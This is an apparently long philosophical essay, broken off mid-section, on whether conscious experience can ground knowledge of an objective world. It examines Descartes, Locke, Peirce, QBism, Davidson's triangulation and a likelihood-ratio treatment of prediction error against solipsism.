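# Can consciousness be the ground of knowledge of an objective reality? Idealism, solipsism and the argument from prediction error

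## What would it take to know an objective world from one's own experience?

The problem of the external world is whether and how a person can know that anything exists beyond their own conscious experience. People learn about tables, stars and other people only through seeing, hearing, touching, remembering and thinking, which are all conscious experiences. An objective world, as most people understand the phrase, exists regardless of what anyone experiences. What justifies a person in inferring such a world from their own experiences?

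Solipsists take the most extreme position, that only my own mind exists. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental, or that mind shapes the world we know, though most of them believe in many minds besides their own. External-world realists hold that we live in a world that exists independently of every mind. One natural argument against solipsism is that my expectations fail, and I can learn to improve them, because something exists beyond my consciousness. How much this argument from prediction error can establish depends on what "beyond" means and what sort of knowledge we are asking for. Philosophers usually put the problem in the first person because each of us faces it about our own experience, so "I" refers to whoever is asking.

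### Descartes's doubts and what survives them

The best-known version of the problem comes from René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes had noticed how many false opinions he had accepted since his youth, and he resolved to discard all his opinions and begin again from the foundations. He would withhold belief from anything not entirely certain, just as he would from something plainly false. A single reason to doubt an opinion was therefore enough for him to set it aside, even if he could not show that it was false.

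The senses sometimes mislead us about small or distant things, but that alone gives Descartes no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. Dreams give him a reason, because he has often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by that same fire while he lay undressed in bed, and he finds no mark that reliably separates waking from sleep. But this doubt has limits. A painter who invents a satyr still combines the limbs of real animals, or at least uses real colours, and Descartes reasons that dream images must likewise have real ingredients, if only shape, size, number, place and time. Dreaming also gives him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

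So Descartes looks for a larger doubt. An all-powerful God could have made it so that there is no earth, sky or extended thing, while everything appears just as it does now. Such a God could even make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Perhaps God is too good for that, but then it is hard to see why God allows us to be wrong even occasionally. Denying that such a God exists doesn't help, Descartes thinks, because the less powerful the cause that made him, the more likely it is that he was made so badly that he is always wrong. He ends by supposing that a powerful, cunning demon does all it can to deceive him, and that sky, earth, colours and sounds are only dream illusions.

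Descartes used the demon as a counterweight to his old opinions while he looked for something certain. He thought those opinions "highly probable", and far more reasonable to believe than to deny, so he kept slipping back into believing them. Readers often think he half believed in the demon, but in his synopsis of the book he remarks that no one of sound mind ever seriously doubted that there is a world. Later philosophers have kept the structure of the argument but replaced the demon with a supercomputer that feeds signals to a brain in a vat. Any supposition that something other than an ordinary world causes my experience is a deceiver hypothesis.

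In the Second Meditation, Descartes considers what survives doubt. If a demon deceives me, then I exist, and "I am, I exist" is true whenever I think it. I can also be certain that I am having experiences, whatever their source. Even if I am asleep and there is no light, noise or heat, I still seem to see, to hear and to grow warm, and Descartes says this "cannot be false". He also briefly raises a possibility that requires no demon. After asking whether some God puts his thoughts into him, he answers that he could perhaps have produced them himself, and he later notes that he imagines many things even against his will. A mind might therefore produce experiences that it does not control.

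Taken strictly, the fixed point doesn't establish that I have a body or that yesterday happened, and almost nobody can argue from so little. In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan T. Moore try to refute solipsism from within their own experience, but they start with somewhat more. They allow themselves introspective knowledge of their current experience, memory back to the start of their inquiry, the concepts they already have, and ordinary scientific reasoning insofar as it presupposes nothing outside experience. Some allowance of this kind seems fair. Bertrand Russell pointed out in *Human Knowledge* (1948) that a solipsist who believes in his own future, or in a past he has forgotten, already relies on principles of inference that lead to beliefs he rejects.

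### Starting point, justification, or what reality consists of

Calling consciousness the "ground" of our knowledge of the world could mean that this knowledge begins with experience, that experience justifies it, or that the world itself consists of experience. A nurse's knowledge that a patient has a fever, for example, begins with a thermometer reading, which she would also cite as her reason for believing it. But the fever does not consist of readings, and the patient had it before the nurse fetched the thermometer.

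Treating experience as the starting point means only that inquiry begins there. According to A. C. Grayling's essay *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science*, Russell largely saw it this way. He assumed throughout that science is true, or at least getting closer to the truth. He wanted to show how a finite subject gets from experience to the reality that science describes, and did not think he had to defend science against doubt.

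A stronger claim is that experience justifies belief in a world, meaning that my having these experiences is itself a good reason to believe in one. A philosopher can accept the starting point and still deny this, as Descartes did. He started from his own consciousness, but thought he had to prove that God exists before sensory experience could justify belief in bodies.

The claim that reality consists of experience is different again, because it concerns the world and not anyone's reasons for belief. David Chalmers (2019), in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, defines idealism this way, as the thesis that all concrete facts hold in virtue of mental facts ("concrete" sets mathematics aside). He describes two routes to it. Some idealists are motivated by worries about scepticism. If the world consists only of appearances, there is no gap between appearance and world for a sceptic to exploit.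 This group includes phenomenalists, who think that statements about objects are really about actual and possible experiences. For them, "there is a table next door" means roughly that anyone who went next door would have experiences as of a table. Other idealists are motivated by puzzles about how consciousness fits into nature, and they readily postulate much that never appears to anyone. On the views that Chalmers groups under "realist idealism", the physical world exists independently of our observations but has a mental inner nature. Someone who holds such a view must still explain how we know that world, as any other realist must.

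### Three grades of independence

"Objective" needs the same treatment, because a thing can be independent of me in weaker and stronger ways.

Something is independent of my will if I do not deliberately control it. When I close my eyes, I see shifting colours against a dark grey background, and I can neither predict nor steer them. Schwitzgebel and Moore use this example to show that independence from the will is a weak grade of independence, because I need not conclude that the colours are anything more than my experience of them.

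Something is independent of my consciousness if it exists whether or not it appears in my stream of experience. Suppose I cannot recall a name, and it comes back to me an hour later. Presumably the name was stored somewhere in the meantime, but not in my experience. This suggests that even an unconscious part of me would meet the standard.

Something is independent of every mind if it exists whether or not any mind, human or divine, perceives or sustains it. Most people think, for example, that a rock on Mars would exist even if no creature had ever evolved to see it and no God sustained it.

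The main positions differ over how many of these grades they accept.

| Position | Is anything independent of my will? | Of my consciousness? | Of every mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow solipsism: only my stream of conscious experience exists | Yes | No | No |
| Wide solipsism: only my mind exists, but it has an unconscious part | Yes | Yes, the unconscious part | No |
| Deceiver hypothesis: a demon, computer or the like causes my experience | Yes | Yes, the deceiver | Not if there is only a demon; yes if there is a computer that no mind sustains |
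| Idealism: reality is at bottom mental | Yes | Usually yes: other minds and what they sustain | No |
| External-world realism: there is a world independent of every mind and we live in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five positions allow for things that resist my will, so resistance alone cannot decide between them. The idealist row simplifies views that differ a good deal. Berkeley thought God's mind sustains the world when no human is looking, while Kant was an idealist only about the world we can know and left room for an unknowable reality behind it.

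If the computer exists independently of all minds, the deceiver hypothesis gets the same three answers as realism. But realism also claims that we live in the mind-independent world and that our hands and dressing gowns are part of it. Proving that something is independent of every mind would therefore not be enough to show that Descartes is really sitting by his fire.

The phrase "external world" obscures much of this. Schwitzgebel and Moore use it for anything beyond my stream of conscious experience, and they accept that an unconscious part of me that was trying to trick the rest would count. The definition is clear and suits their purpose, but a reader who is thinking of rocks on Mars will read more into the phrase than they mean by it.

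### Believing solipsism and failing to rule it out

Solipsism is peculiar because, as Russell noted, it is a single doctrine only if it is true. If it is true, it is the claim that Bertrand Russell alone exists. If it is false and he has readers, it is a different claim for each reader, that she alone exists.

Russell also liked to tell a story about the logician Christine Ladd-Franklin, who had supposedly written to him that she was a solipsist and was surprised that there were no others. Adam Trybus checked the letters in *Two of a Kind* and found that Russell had distorted the story. She did call herself a solipsist, and the only one so far as she could make out, but she did not mean that nobody else existed. She held that a solipsist may say "so much is true" but must refrain from adding "no more is true". She also called herself a hypothetical realist, meaning that she took physical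 objects to be a hypothesis that goes beyond the facts of experience, without denying that they exist. Russell replied that he was inclined to agree with her, though he was reluctant to give up the view that the external world is to some degree probable.

The joke works only if we confuse believing that nothing else exists with being unable to rule it out. *Skepticism*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes belief and disbelief from suspended judgement, and treats each as an attitude that can be justified or unjustified. We are right to suspend judgement about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A sceptic about the external world thinks we should do the same about whether hands and trees exist. Showing that solipsism is unreasonable to believe does not answer the sceptic, who never believed it. Scepticism doesn't support solipsism either, since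 "nothing else exists" goes beyond the evidence of experience just as "there are trees" does.

### The underdetermination argument

The possibility of a demon does not by itself take away my reasons for believing in trees. Santiago Echeverri explains in *Skepticism* (2025) that the sceptic also needs a principle about reasons, which can be drawn from everyday life. Suppose I look at an animal and believe it is a zebra, but I have no idea how zebras differ from crocodiles. I know that nothing is both, and I have no reason to favour "zebra" over "crocodile", so it seems I have no reason to believe it is a zebra. The sceptic can then replace the crocodile with a deceiver who gives me exactly the experience I would have if a zebra stood in front of me. Echeverri sets out the resulting argument for the single belief about the zebra, but applied to the source of my experience as a whole, it runs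 as follows.

1. My experience could be just as it is whether it came from an ordinary world, from another mind such as a demon's or God's, from a computer, from an unconscious part of me, or from no source at all.
2. These accounts are rivals: if one of them is the whole truth about the source of my experience, the others are false.
3. My experience is all the evidence I have to go on, and nothing in it favours one account over the rest.
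4. If my evidence does not favour a belief over a rival that I can see to be incompatible with it, I have no justification for that belief.
5. Knowledge requires justification.
6. So I do not know which account is true, and in particular I do not know that the ordinary one is.

The same experience is compatible with rival hypotheses about its source, a problem called underdetermination. Most philosophers who discuss the argument today agree that its conclusion is absurd, but that doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. They study it because, if the reasoning is valid and the conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false, and we learn something by finding out which.

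The argument is in one respect more threatening than Descartes's, because it sets a lower standard for knowledge. Descartes demanded certainty, and a critic can fairly answer that we get by very well without it. The six steps require only that my evidence slightly favour an objective world over the alternatives. Guido Tana (2023), in *Motivating (Underdetermination) Scepticism*, repeats the remark that scepticism "needs only a tie to win". If the third premise is right, Descartes was not entitled even to say that his old opinions were highly probable.

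Many textbooks use a shorter argument instead. If I have justification for believing that here is a hand, then I have justification for believing that no demon is faking it. But I have no justification for believing that no demon is faking it, so I have none for believing that here is a hand. This argument relies on a closure principle, according to which justification carries over from a belief to whatever obviously follows from it. Tana objects that the second step, that I have no justification for ruling out the demon, is already a sceptical conclusion and needs its own argument, which underdetermination provides. Some epistemologists disagree and think closure is enough. The longer version is still more useful for comparing accounts of where experience comes from, because it states the rival accounts explicitly.

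How many of those rivals I have to rule out depends on the degree of independence I want to establish. To show that something exists independently of my consciousness, I only have to rule out narrow solipsism, even if that something turns out to be a demon. To show that something exists independently of every mind, I must also rule out wide solipsism, the demon and idealism. To establish realism, I must rule out the computer as well.

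Philosophers have tried three kinds of answer, which Schwitzgebel and Moore distinguish in much the same way. Some, including Descartes and later Kant, have looked for a proof. They argued that what I find in my own consciousness could not be there unless something else existed, which would overturn the first premise. Others, including Russell, have relied on inference to the best explanation. They accept the ordinary world because they think it explains my experience better than its rivals do, which would break the tie in the third premise. A third group, notably G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, have rejected the question. They denied that we need an argument from private experience before we can justifiably believe in a world.

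## Does surprise show that something exists outside my mind?

The simplest argument against solipsism is that my experience often goes against my will and my expectations, so I cannot be its source. Descartes remarks in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* that most of his sensory ideas come to him unexpectedly, and that long before he began to doubt, he believed they came from outside him.

What I want to happen can differ from what I expect to happen. A dentist's drill hurts against my will, but exactly as I expected. A poor darts player may be astonished to hit the bullseye she was aiming for. Older versions of the argument rely mostly on the will, and later ones on expectation.

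### Descartes's unknown faculty

In *Meditations III-IV*, Descartes provisionally sorts his ideas into those that are innate, those he made up, such as sirens and hippogriffs, and those that seem to come from outside him, such as a noise or the heat of a fire. He then asks why he believed that the last group came from outside. His reasons are that nature seems to have taught him so and that these ideas do not depend on his will, since he feels the heat whether he wants to or not.

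Neither reason satisfies Descartes. "Taught by nature" only means that he has a spontaneous impulse to believe that his sensory ideas come from external things, and such impulses have often led him to choose badly. Nor does the fact that these ideas are independent of his will prove that they come from outside him, since his impulses often oppose his will even though they are in him. Some faculty he does not yet know well enough might produce his sensory ideas without help from external things, as he has always supposed happens in dreams. And even if the ideas do come from external things, they need not resemble them. For example, the sun looks small, but he concludes from astronomical reasoning that it is several times larger than the earth.

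In the Sixth Meditation of the *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes appeals to involuntariness again, this time to conclude that bodies exist. Newman (1994), in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World*, reconstructs the argument to explain why this observation should succeed here after failing earlier. A simplified version follows.

1. I am a thing whose whole essence is to think.
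2. Nothing goes on in such a thing without its being aware of it. So if some power of mine were producing an idea, I would be aware of producing it.
3. My ability to sense is passive, so some active power, in me or in something else, must produce my sensory ideas.
4. I am not aware of producing my involuntary sensory ideas.
5. So something other than me produces them, which must be a body, God or some other created thing.
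6. God has given me a strong inclination to believe that bodies produce them, and no means of discovering otherwise. If they came from anywhere else, God would be a deceiver.
7. God is no deceiver, so bodies exist.

The second step, which Newman calls the transparency doctrine, rules out the unknown faculty. Newman relies partly on Descartes's letters to find this doctrine, because the Sixth Meditation is unclear. In a letter of 1640, Descartes says he has proved that nothing can be in his mind without his being aware of it, and that this follows from the mind's being essentially a thinking thing. In the Third Meditation he had not yet established this claim about the mind's essence, so he could not yet trust introspection to find everything at work in him.

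Newman sees that the doctrine has to be quite demanding. I must be aware of everything my mind does and also of which of its operations are active. Even that may not be enough. Suppose I try to imagine a triangle, and without my knowing it, the effort also causes a sensory idea that I take to be involuntary. I would be aware of the effort but not that it had caused the idea. Newman suspects that Descartes thought we are aware of these causal relations too, but finds the texts inconclusive.

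The transparency doctrine is very hard to believe. Descartes could accept that I have idle powers I have never noticed, but not that an unnoticed power is producing my ideas. Yet when a forgotten name comes back to me an hour later, that suggests something in me was active without my noticing. Descartes rules out the unknown faculty by denying that the mind has an unconscious part, which amounts to assuming that wide solipsism is false.

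Even if we grant Descartes the doctrine, his first five steps establish only that the cause is "something other than me". That means something other than my thinking, so my own brain would count. Newman points out that the argument also has to work for dreams, because Descartes has not yet shown that he is awake, and Descartes does think that the body causes the involuntary images in dreams. He needs the appeal to God to conclude that the cause is bodies. Those bodies still depend on a mind, since he argues in the Third Meditation that whatever lasts needs a cause to keep it in existence from moment to moment, and he traces all such causes back to God.

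### Locke and the noonday sun

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke allows that he is less certain of things outside him than of his own existence, but thinks he is certain enough, even without proof, to call it knowledge. He argues that having the idea of a thing is no more evidence that it exists than a picture of a man is evidence that the man exists. For Locke, the evidence comes from actually receiving ideas through the senses. With his eyes shut, he can call up or dismiss the idea of the sun at will, but if he turns his eyes to the sun at noon, he cannot avoid the light. He infers that something outside him must cause the sensation.

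Locke is right that seeing differs from remembering. But he writes as though every experience must be either a memory I control or the effect of an outside object, and a tune I cannot get out of my head is neither.

One of Locke's supporting reasons is that people who lack a sense organ never have the ideas that belong to it, and that the organs cannot produce these ideas unaided, or else our eyes would produce colours in the dark. This presupposes that we have sense organs, which a solipsist doubts. Also, I do see faint colours when I close my eyes. Locke also observes that the heat of a fire hurts while the memory of it doesn't, but this difference doesn't establish where either experience comes from.

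Locke's best example is writing. Before he moves his pen, he can say which letters will appear on the paper. Once they are there, he cannot change them by wishing, and if another man reads them aloud, Locke hears the sounds he had planned. This does look like evidence of something that lasts, and it is impressive because the experiences fit together so well over time. His inability to change the letters by wishing is only a small part of that fit.

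Locke recommends that anyone who suspects life is one long dream put a hand into a glass furnace. The pain will give him all the certainty he needs in order to act. A solipsist could sensibly act on it too, because she has as much reason as anyone to avoid pain, but that certainty does not establish what causes the pain.

### Resistance and shock

Descartes and Locke both argue from an effect in the mind to a cause outside it. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey denied that we come to believe in the world this way. The Charnel-House's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2013), a blog essay, discusses his 1890 essay on the origin and justification of that belief and quotes him at length. Dilthey also rejected the view that consciousness contains the reality of the world as an immediate fact. In his view, I discover that reality when I try to do something and meet resistance, and this experience is "the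 first germ of the ego and the world". I learn what "self" and "other" mean from the same encounter, so I do not start out as a complete self and then look for something else. Dilthey drew the line between "I" and "not-I" in willing, not in thought as J. G. Fichte had earlier done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* describes our first access to the world, on Dilthey's account, as felt rather than inferred.

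If Dilthey is right, people never inferred that there is a world outside them, so Descartes's complaint about a hasty inference misdescribes how they came to believe in it. But Dilthey also wanted to justify the belief, and whether resistance can justify it depends on where the resistance comes from. When I try to sleep and can't, part of me resists my will as stubbornly as a locked door would. Dilthey's "other" is whatever my will runs up against, and The Charnel-House observes that he left its character underspecified, as that which resists in general. His account therefore establishes, almost by definition, that the "other" is independent of my will, and it is hard to see how it could establish more.

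The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that I meet resistance even when I am not trying to do anything. In *Ego and Non-Ego*, he divides awareness into feeling, volition and cognition. A mere feeling is a quality that does not yet belong to any definite subject. Volition always has two sides, such as effort and resistance. Peirce counts expectation as a passive kind of volition, because the mind has inertia and tends to stay in the state it is in. When something unexpected forces itself on me, it checks this inertia and I feel a shock. He compares the shock to a water hammer, the bang in a pipe when a valve suddenly stops the moving water. He says that if we could measure the force of the blow, we would know how much energy the expectation had.

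Peirce holds that "every perception is more or less unexpected", so some shock, usually slight, accompanies perception all the time. He hypothesizes that this slight shock *is* the sense of externality, the sense that a "non-ego" (something other than me) is present, and that it helps us tell perception from dreaming. In his example, I have a sensation when an ear-splitting locomotive whistle starts, but it fades within a fraction of a minute even though the noise continues. I have a second sensation at the instant the whistle stops. Between the two there is only a state of feeling. So the sense of something outside me comes from the change, whether to noise or to silence.

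Peirce thinks surprise feels like contact with something else because we can learn of a force only by something like opposing it. If I push against a heavy door, I oppose it on purpose. If I am only looking or listening, my expectations provide the opposition without my intending it. Either way, I am aware in a single act of both myself and something acting on me, and Peirce takes the sense of externality in perception to be a sense of powerlessness.

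This is a plausible description of what it feels like to hear a whistle, but a less plausible one of what it feels like to see furniture. I have looked at the same kitchen wall for years and it no longer surprises me, yet it seems just as external as a bird that flies into the window. Peirce would have to reply that a very faint shock remains, which is difficult to check. He says he has tested his hypothesis by experiment, but he does not report the results.

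Peirce describes the feeling as an awareness of a non-ego, something other than the self, but he does not argue here that it is *evidence* of one or try to persuade anyone who denies that a non-ego exists. The feeling would favour an outside world only if I were more likely to have it with such a world than without one. But on Peirce's account, it arises whenever an experience upsets my expectations, and an experience from any source, even a nightmare, could do that. Peirce also says that the shock is useful because it calls for an explanation, which seems right, but many different explanations might account for it.

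### QBism's answer to solipsism

A recent version of the argument comes from physics. Quantum theory generally gives only probabilities for measurement outcomes, and physicists disagree about what these probabilities are. According to QBism, short for quantum Bayesianism, they are one person's degrees of belief. In *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence*, Fuchs and Schack (2013) hold that even a probability of 1 is a degree of belief, and that a measurement creates its result rather than revealing a value that was already there.

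Fuchs and Schack (2014), in *Quantum Measurement and the Paulian Idea*, call quantum mechanics a "single-user theory". The user, or agent, acts on something outside her, which they call a system, and considers the consequences she might experience. Her degree of belief that she will experience a particular consequence, labelled *k*, should be

Prob(*k*) = Trace(*ρE<sub>k</sub>*)

Here *E<sub>k</sub>* is a matrix representing the consequence, *ρ* is a matrix summarising the agent's beliefs, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the Born rule, which physicists ordinarily use to derive probabilities from the state of a physical system. For Fuchs and Schack, no such state exists outside the agent's head. The rule keeps her expectations consistent with one another, and the outcome is her personal experience, so critics understandably suspect solipsism.

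Fuchs and Schack reject the charge. They point out that anyone can use a single-user theory, and that I should assume other people's encounters with quantum systems are like mine. Their account also begins by dividing the world into an agent and an external system, because a measurement is an action and needs an autonomous system to act on. They argue that the agent chooses what to do but not which consequence follows. He needs probabilities because the outcome is "not a product of his desires, whims, or fancies".

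Appealing to a division between agent and system assumes an external world without showing that one exists. Fuchs and Schack list things external to the agent among their primitive notions, which the theory starts from and does not derive. A solipsist could even use the Born rule, treating "system" as a label for some of her expectations.

The appeal to what the agent cannot control is a real argument, but it is an old one, and Descartes's objection applies to it. An unknown faculty of mine could produce outcomes that I neither choose nor foresee. QBism may even help the solipsist a little. Fuchs and Schack think that outcomes come about on the spot and could not have been predicted from anything in the agent or the system. If nothing has to determine an outcome in advance, the solipsist can ask why anything has to determine her experience in advance. They would answer that an external system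 still has to take part, but that is the assumption she is questioning.

The reply is an adequate defence of QBism. Critics had alleged that the theory leads to solipsism, so Fuchs and Schack only need to show that it includes an external world, and it does. They also endorse the writer Martin Gardner's opinion that the external world is better confirmed than any other empirical hypothesis. But Gardner was appealing to human experience throughout history, and QBism adds nothing to that evidence.

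### How far the inference gets

These arguments, at least those that offer a justification, are roughly the same. Some of my experiences go against my will or expectations, so I do not deliberately produce them. Therefore, something else must produce them, something outside my consciousness and indeed outside my mind.

The argument's first step is secure, because experience does not always follow the will. Schwitzgebel once picked up a deck of cards, or seemed to, and tried hard to will that he would draw the queen of clubs. He drew the ten of diamonds. This would refute solipsists if they had to believe that they control everything they experience, but they don't have to believe that. Schwitzgebel and Moore find hints of this version of solipsism in Locke, Berkeley and Fichte, and dismiss it as a "flimsy cousin" of the view they want to test.

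The claim that something else must produce the experience assumes that every experience has a producer, as Descartes did when he said that a passive faculty needs an active one. A narrow solipsist denies this. To her, the colours she sees with her eyes closed may be patterns or randomness in the stream of experience, with nothing behind them. She can say the same about the ten of diamonds. Schwitzgebel and Moore compare this to how we think about matter. If some physical events are irreducibly random, or some physical laws have no explanation, we don't have to believe in immaterial things behind them. Many people will find it unsatisfying to leave so much unexplained, and perhaps they are right. But then their objection is that narrow solipsism explains experience badly, and they need more than surprise to establish that.

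Even if every experience has a cause, that cause might be another experience. If I look at a bright lamp and then away, I see an afterimage in a colour I did not choose and may not have predicted. A solipsist can say that the earlier experience caused the later one by a law she has yet to discover, with no lamp or eye involved.

Showing that the cause lies outside my consciousness would refute narrow solipsism, but the cause could still be Descartes's unknown faculty in my mind. Descartes could exclude that only by insisting that the mind is aware of everything at work in it. If I could show that the cause lies outside my mind, it might still be another mind. Berkeley began from the same involuntary ideas and concluded that a spirit produces them.

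Surprise alone shows only that something is independent of my will. This is the weakest grade of independence, and the independent thing may be only the experience itself. A solipsist who draws a card she neither wanted nor expected must give up the idea that her wishes and expectations settle what she will experience, but she can remain a solipsist.

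## What do error and learning add to the argument?

A single surprise is weak evidence of anything outside me, but a series of surprises that I gradually learn to avoid may be better evidence. Suppose I move to the coast and keep looking at a rock just off the beach. It is under water at noon on my first day, so I expect the same every day. A week later it is dry at noon. After several more mistakes, I work out that high tide comes about every twelve hours and twenty-five minutes. From then on I am usually right, even when I look at three in the morning, which I have never done before.

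The argument from prediction error generalises from cases like this one.

1. I predict what I will experience, and some of my predictions are wrong.
2. When I revise my expectations in response to these errors, the new expectations succeed more often, even in cases I had not met while I was learning.
3. This pattern of error followed by lasting improvement needs an explanation.
4. The best explanation is that something beyond my consciousness has a stable structure, which my beliefs can match or miss.
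5. So something probably exists beyond my consciousness.

Learning adds a second step to the argument. If my experience were random, I would often be surprised, but I would have no way to improve my predictions. My predictions do improve, which suggests that whatever upset my earlier expectations had an order I could discover.

The argument is about the source of this order. Donald Davidson asked a more basic question about what I have to understand to recognise that I was wrong at all.

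### The idea of being wrong

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He thinks a creature without beliefs could be startled but not surprised. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing in the coin but also notice the contrast between his earlier and later states of mind, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. That requires the concept of a belief, which is the concept of something that can be true or false. Davidson concludes that he has "the idea of an objective reality which is independent of my belief".

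By this standard, a lot of successful adaptation involves no recognition of error. In *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995), Davidson discusses an earthworm that eats poison. The worm has only responded to a stimulus and has not mistaken the poison for food, though an observer might call this a mistake.

If Davidson is right, a solipsist who admits to having been wrong already has the idea of objective truth. She could hardly reject that idea, since she thinks solipsism is true whatever the rest of us believe. But a truth that doesn't depend on belief may still depend on consciousness. Suppose I believe my headache will be gone by noon, and at noon my head still hurts. My belief was false however firmly I held it, but the pain that made it false was part of my experience. A narrow solipsist can therefore make mistakes and recognise them without admitting that anything exists beyond her consciousness.

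Having the idea of an objective world also doesn't guarantee that there is one, as Davidson concedes in *The Problem of Objectivity*. He argues that nobody can have just one belief. To wonder whether I am seeing a black snake, I must already believe many true things about snakes, such as that they are animals and have no feet. But these general truths only describe what a snake would be like if there were one, so they would hold even if there were none. Davidson admits that he has not yet shown why it is absurd to doubt that the external world exists.

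Davidson also makes a bolder claim, that I can get the idea of objective truth only by communicating with someone else. If true, this would refute solipsism. To understand another speaker, I have to think about the same things she does, and we need a common subject even to disagree. Davidson compares this to triangulation. A person fixed in one place can tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can observe it from two places and calculate the distance from the angles and the length of the line between those places. For objectivity, two speakers occupy the two places, and their language is the line.

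Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove that there is no other way to get the idea, and he offers the analogy in place of a proof. He also discusses a story by Donald Weiss that is awkward for his view. Arthur, an intelligent creature from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has no language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. Since Arthur has never communicated with anyone, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised, which is hard to accept when Arthur behaves so much like a puzzled person.

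Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that one thinker can provide both points of view by looking twice. From a distance, I believe a man is standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, I see only a small withered tree where I thought he was. I also believe that men do not turn into trees and that trees do not spring up in minutes, so I have to give up one of my beliefs. If I have the concept of belief, I now have a use for the idea that one of mine was false. Someone who corrects her own failed predictions does much the same thing without needing a companion.

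Ludwig also asks whether Davidson's argument needs real communication or only apparent communication. A brain in a vat that seemed to talk to other people would have just as much use for the contrast between its own view and theirs. Barry Stroud raised this difficulty in 1968 for any argument that starts from our having a concept and concludes that the concept applies to something. Stroud thought that such an argument must rely on a verification principle, roughly that a concept is meaningful only if we can tell whether it applies. Ludwig claims only that Davidson's argument is incomplete without an answer to this difficulty, not that the sceptic is right about it.

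So Davidson may well be right about what it takes to recognise an error, but this doesn't establish that anything outside my consciousness caused the error or allowed me to correct it. The argument has to rely on explanation to establish that.

### Twenty predictions

Suppose I learn the rhythm of the tide, then write down twenty predictions about whether the rock will be under water when I look, and all twenty come true. To see which hypothesis this favours, I compare the probability of my success under each. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence should change the odds.

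If my stream of experience is patternless, nothing I have seen makes water more or less likely the next time I look. Each prediction has a one-half chance of success, and the probability that all twenty succeed is 2<sup>-20</sup>, or about one in a million. In a lawful world, a storm or a large wave might still upset a prediction, so let each one have a 90% chance. The probability that all twenty succeed is then 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12. (This looks low only because someone who is right 90% of the time usually makes a mistake or two in twenty attempts.)

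| Hypothesis | Chance that each prediction succeeds | Chance that all twenty succeed | How strongly the result favours a lawful world over this hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful world | 0.9 | About 0.12 | – |
| A patternless stream of experience | 0.5 | About 0.00000095 | About 127,000 to 1 |
| A lawful stream of experience with nothing behind it | 0.9 | About 0.12 | 1 to 1 |

A ratio of 127,000 is enough to overcome a strong prejudice. If I had started out thinking a patternless stream was a thousand times as probable as a lawful world, I would now think the lawful world was about 127 times as probable.

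It matters that I wrote the predictions down first, because a rule chosen afterwards can fit by luck. Twenty observations of "wet" or "dry" can form about a million sequences, so if I tried a million arbitrary rules on observations I had already made, I would expect about one to fit, even in a patternless stream. But that rule would probably fail on the next twenty.

The problem is the last row of the table, where my experiences follow the same twelve-hour rhythm, with the same occasional exceptions, but there is no sea, rock or anything else behind them. My predictions would succeed just as often, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Making more predictions wouldn't help, because both hypotheses give every new result the same probability. Learning is therefore no evidence against a solipsist who thinks that experience obeys laws of its own, though it is strong evidence against one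 who thinks that experience is patternless.

Lawful solipsism is also more natural than it may seem. Schwitzgebel and Moore point out that when I seem to move my eyes to the left, my visual field seems to shift to the right, and that when I seem to see a sphere and reach for it, I seem to feel one. Laws might connect the sight and the touch directly, as John Stuart Mill suggested, without a real sphere to link them. For someone who takes solipsism seriously, a real sphere would be a whole new kind of thing, and that should count heavily against introducing one just to connect the two experiences.

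### Does it count that realism predicted the result?

If the two views fit my experience equally well, perhaps they differ in how they came to fit it. Kevin McCain used this idea against scepticism in 2012. He relied on weak predictivism, the thesis that it is a good sign when a theory predicts data instead of being adjusted to fit data we already have. The prediction may have no value in itself and only indicate that the theory has some other merit. On this approach, the belief in an ordinary world gains support because it predicts what I will experience next, while a sceptical hypothesis is adjusted afterwards to fit what I experienced.

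A published reply objected that weak predictivism seems uncontroversial only because it is vague. Philosophers agree that successful prediction indicates some merit in a theory, but they disagree about what that merit is. McCain therefore needs either a stronger thesis than others have defended, or a more precise one and an argument that it still counts against scepticism.

Schwitzgebel and Moore have a similar complaint about solipsists who protect their view from every test. Such a solipsist might say that she will experience whatever she would experience if there were a world. Her hypothesis is a copy of its competitor and makes no new predictions, so it is a poor one by ordinary scientific standards. This criticism of her seems fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who kept a diary of her experiences of the rock. She would not be copying anything, because she could find the rhythm of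 the tide without mentioning a sea and write down her twenty predictions in advance.

### The porter at the door

David Hume noticed that experience is less regular than this solipsist needs it to be. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asks why we believe that things continue to exist when we do not perceive them, and he traces the belief to what he calls constancy and coherence. Things show constancy when they look the same after an interruption, as Hume's mountains, houses and trees do when he looks away and back. They show coherence when they change in familiar ways. When Hume returns to his room after an hour, the fire has burned down, as he has often watched fires do in that time.

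Hume then describes sitting in his room when he hears a door open behind him, and a porter brings him a letter from a distant friend. He has always found that this noise goes with a moving door, but now he hears it and sees no door. If only his perceptions existed, this would be an exception to the rule. He preserves the rule by supposing that the door was there although he did not see it. For similar reasons, he supposes that the stairs the porter climbed still exist and that ferries carried the letter.

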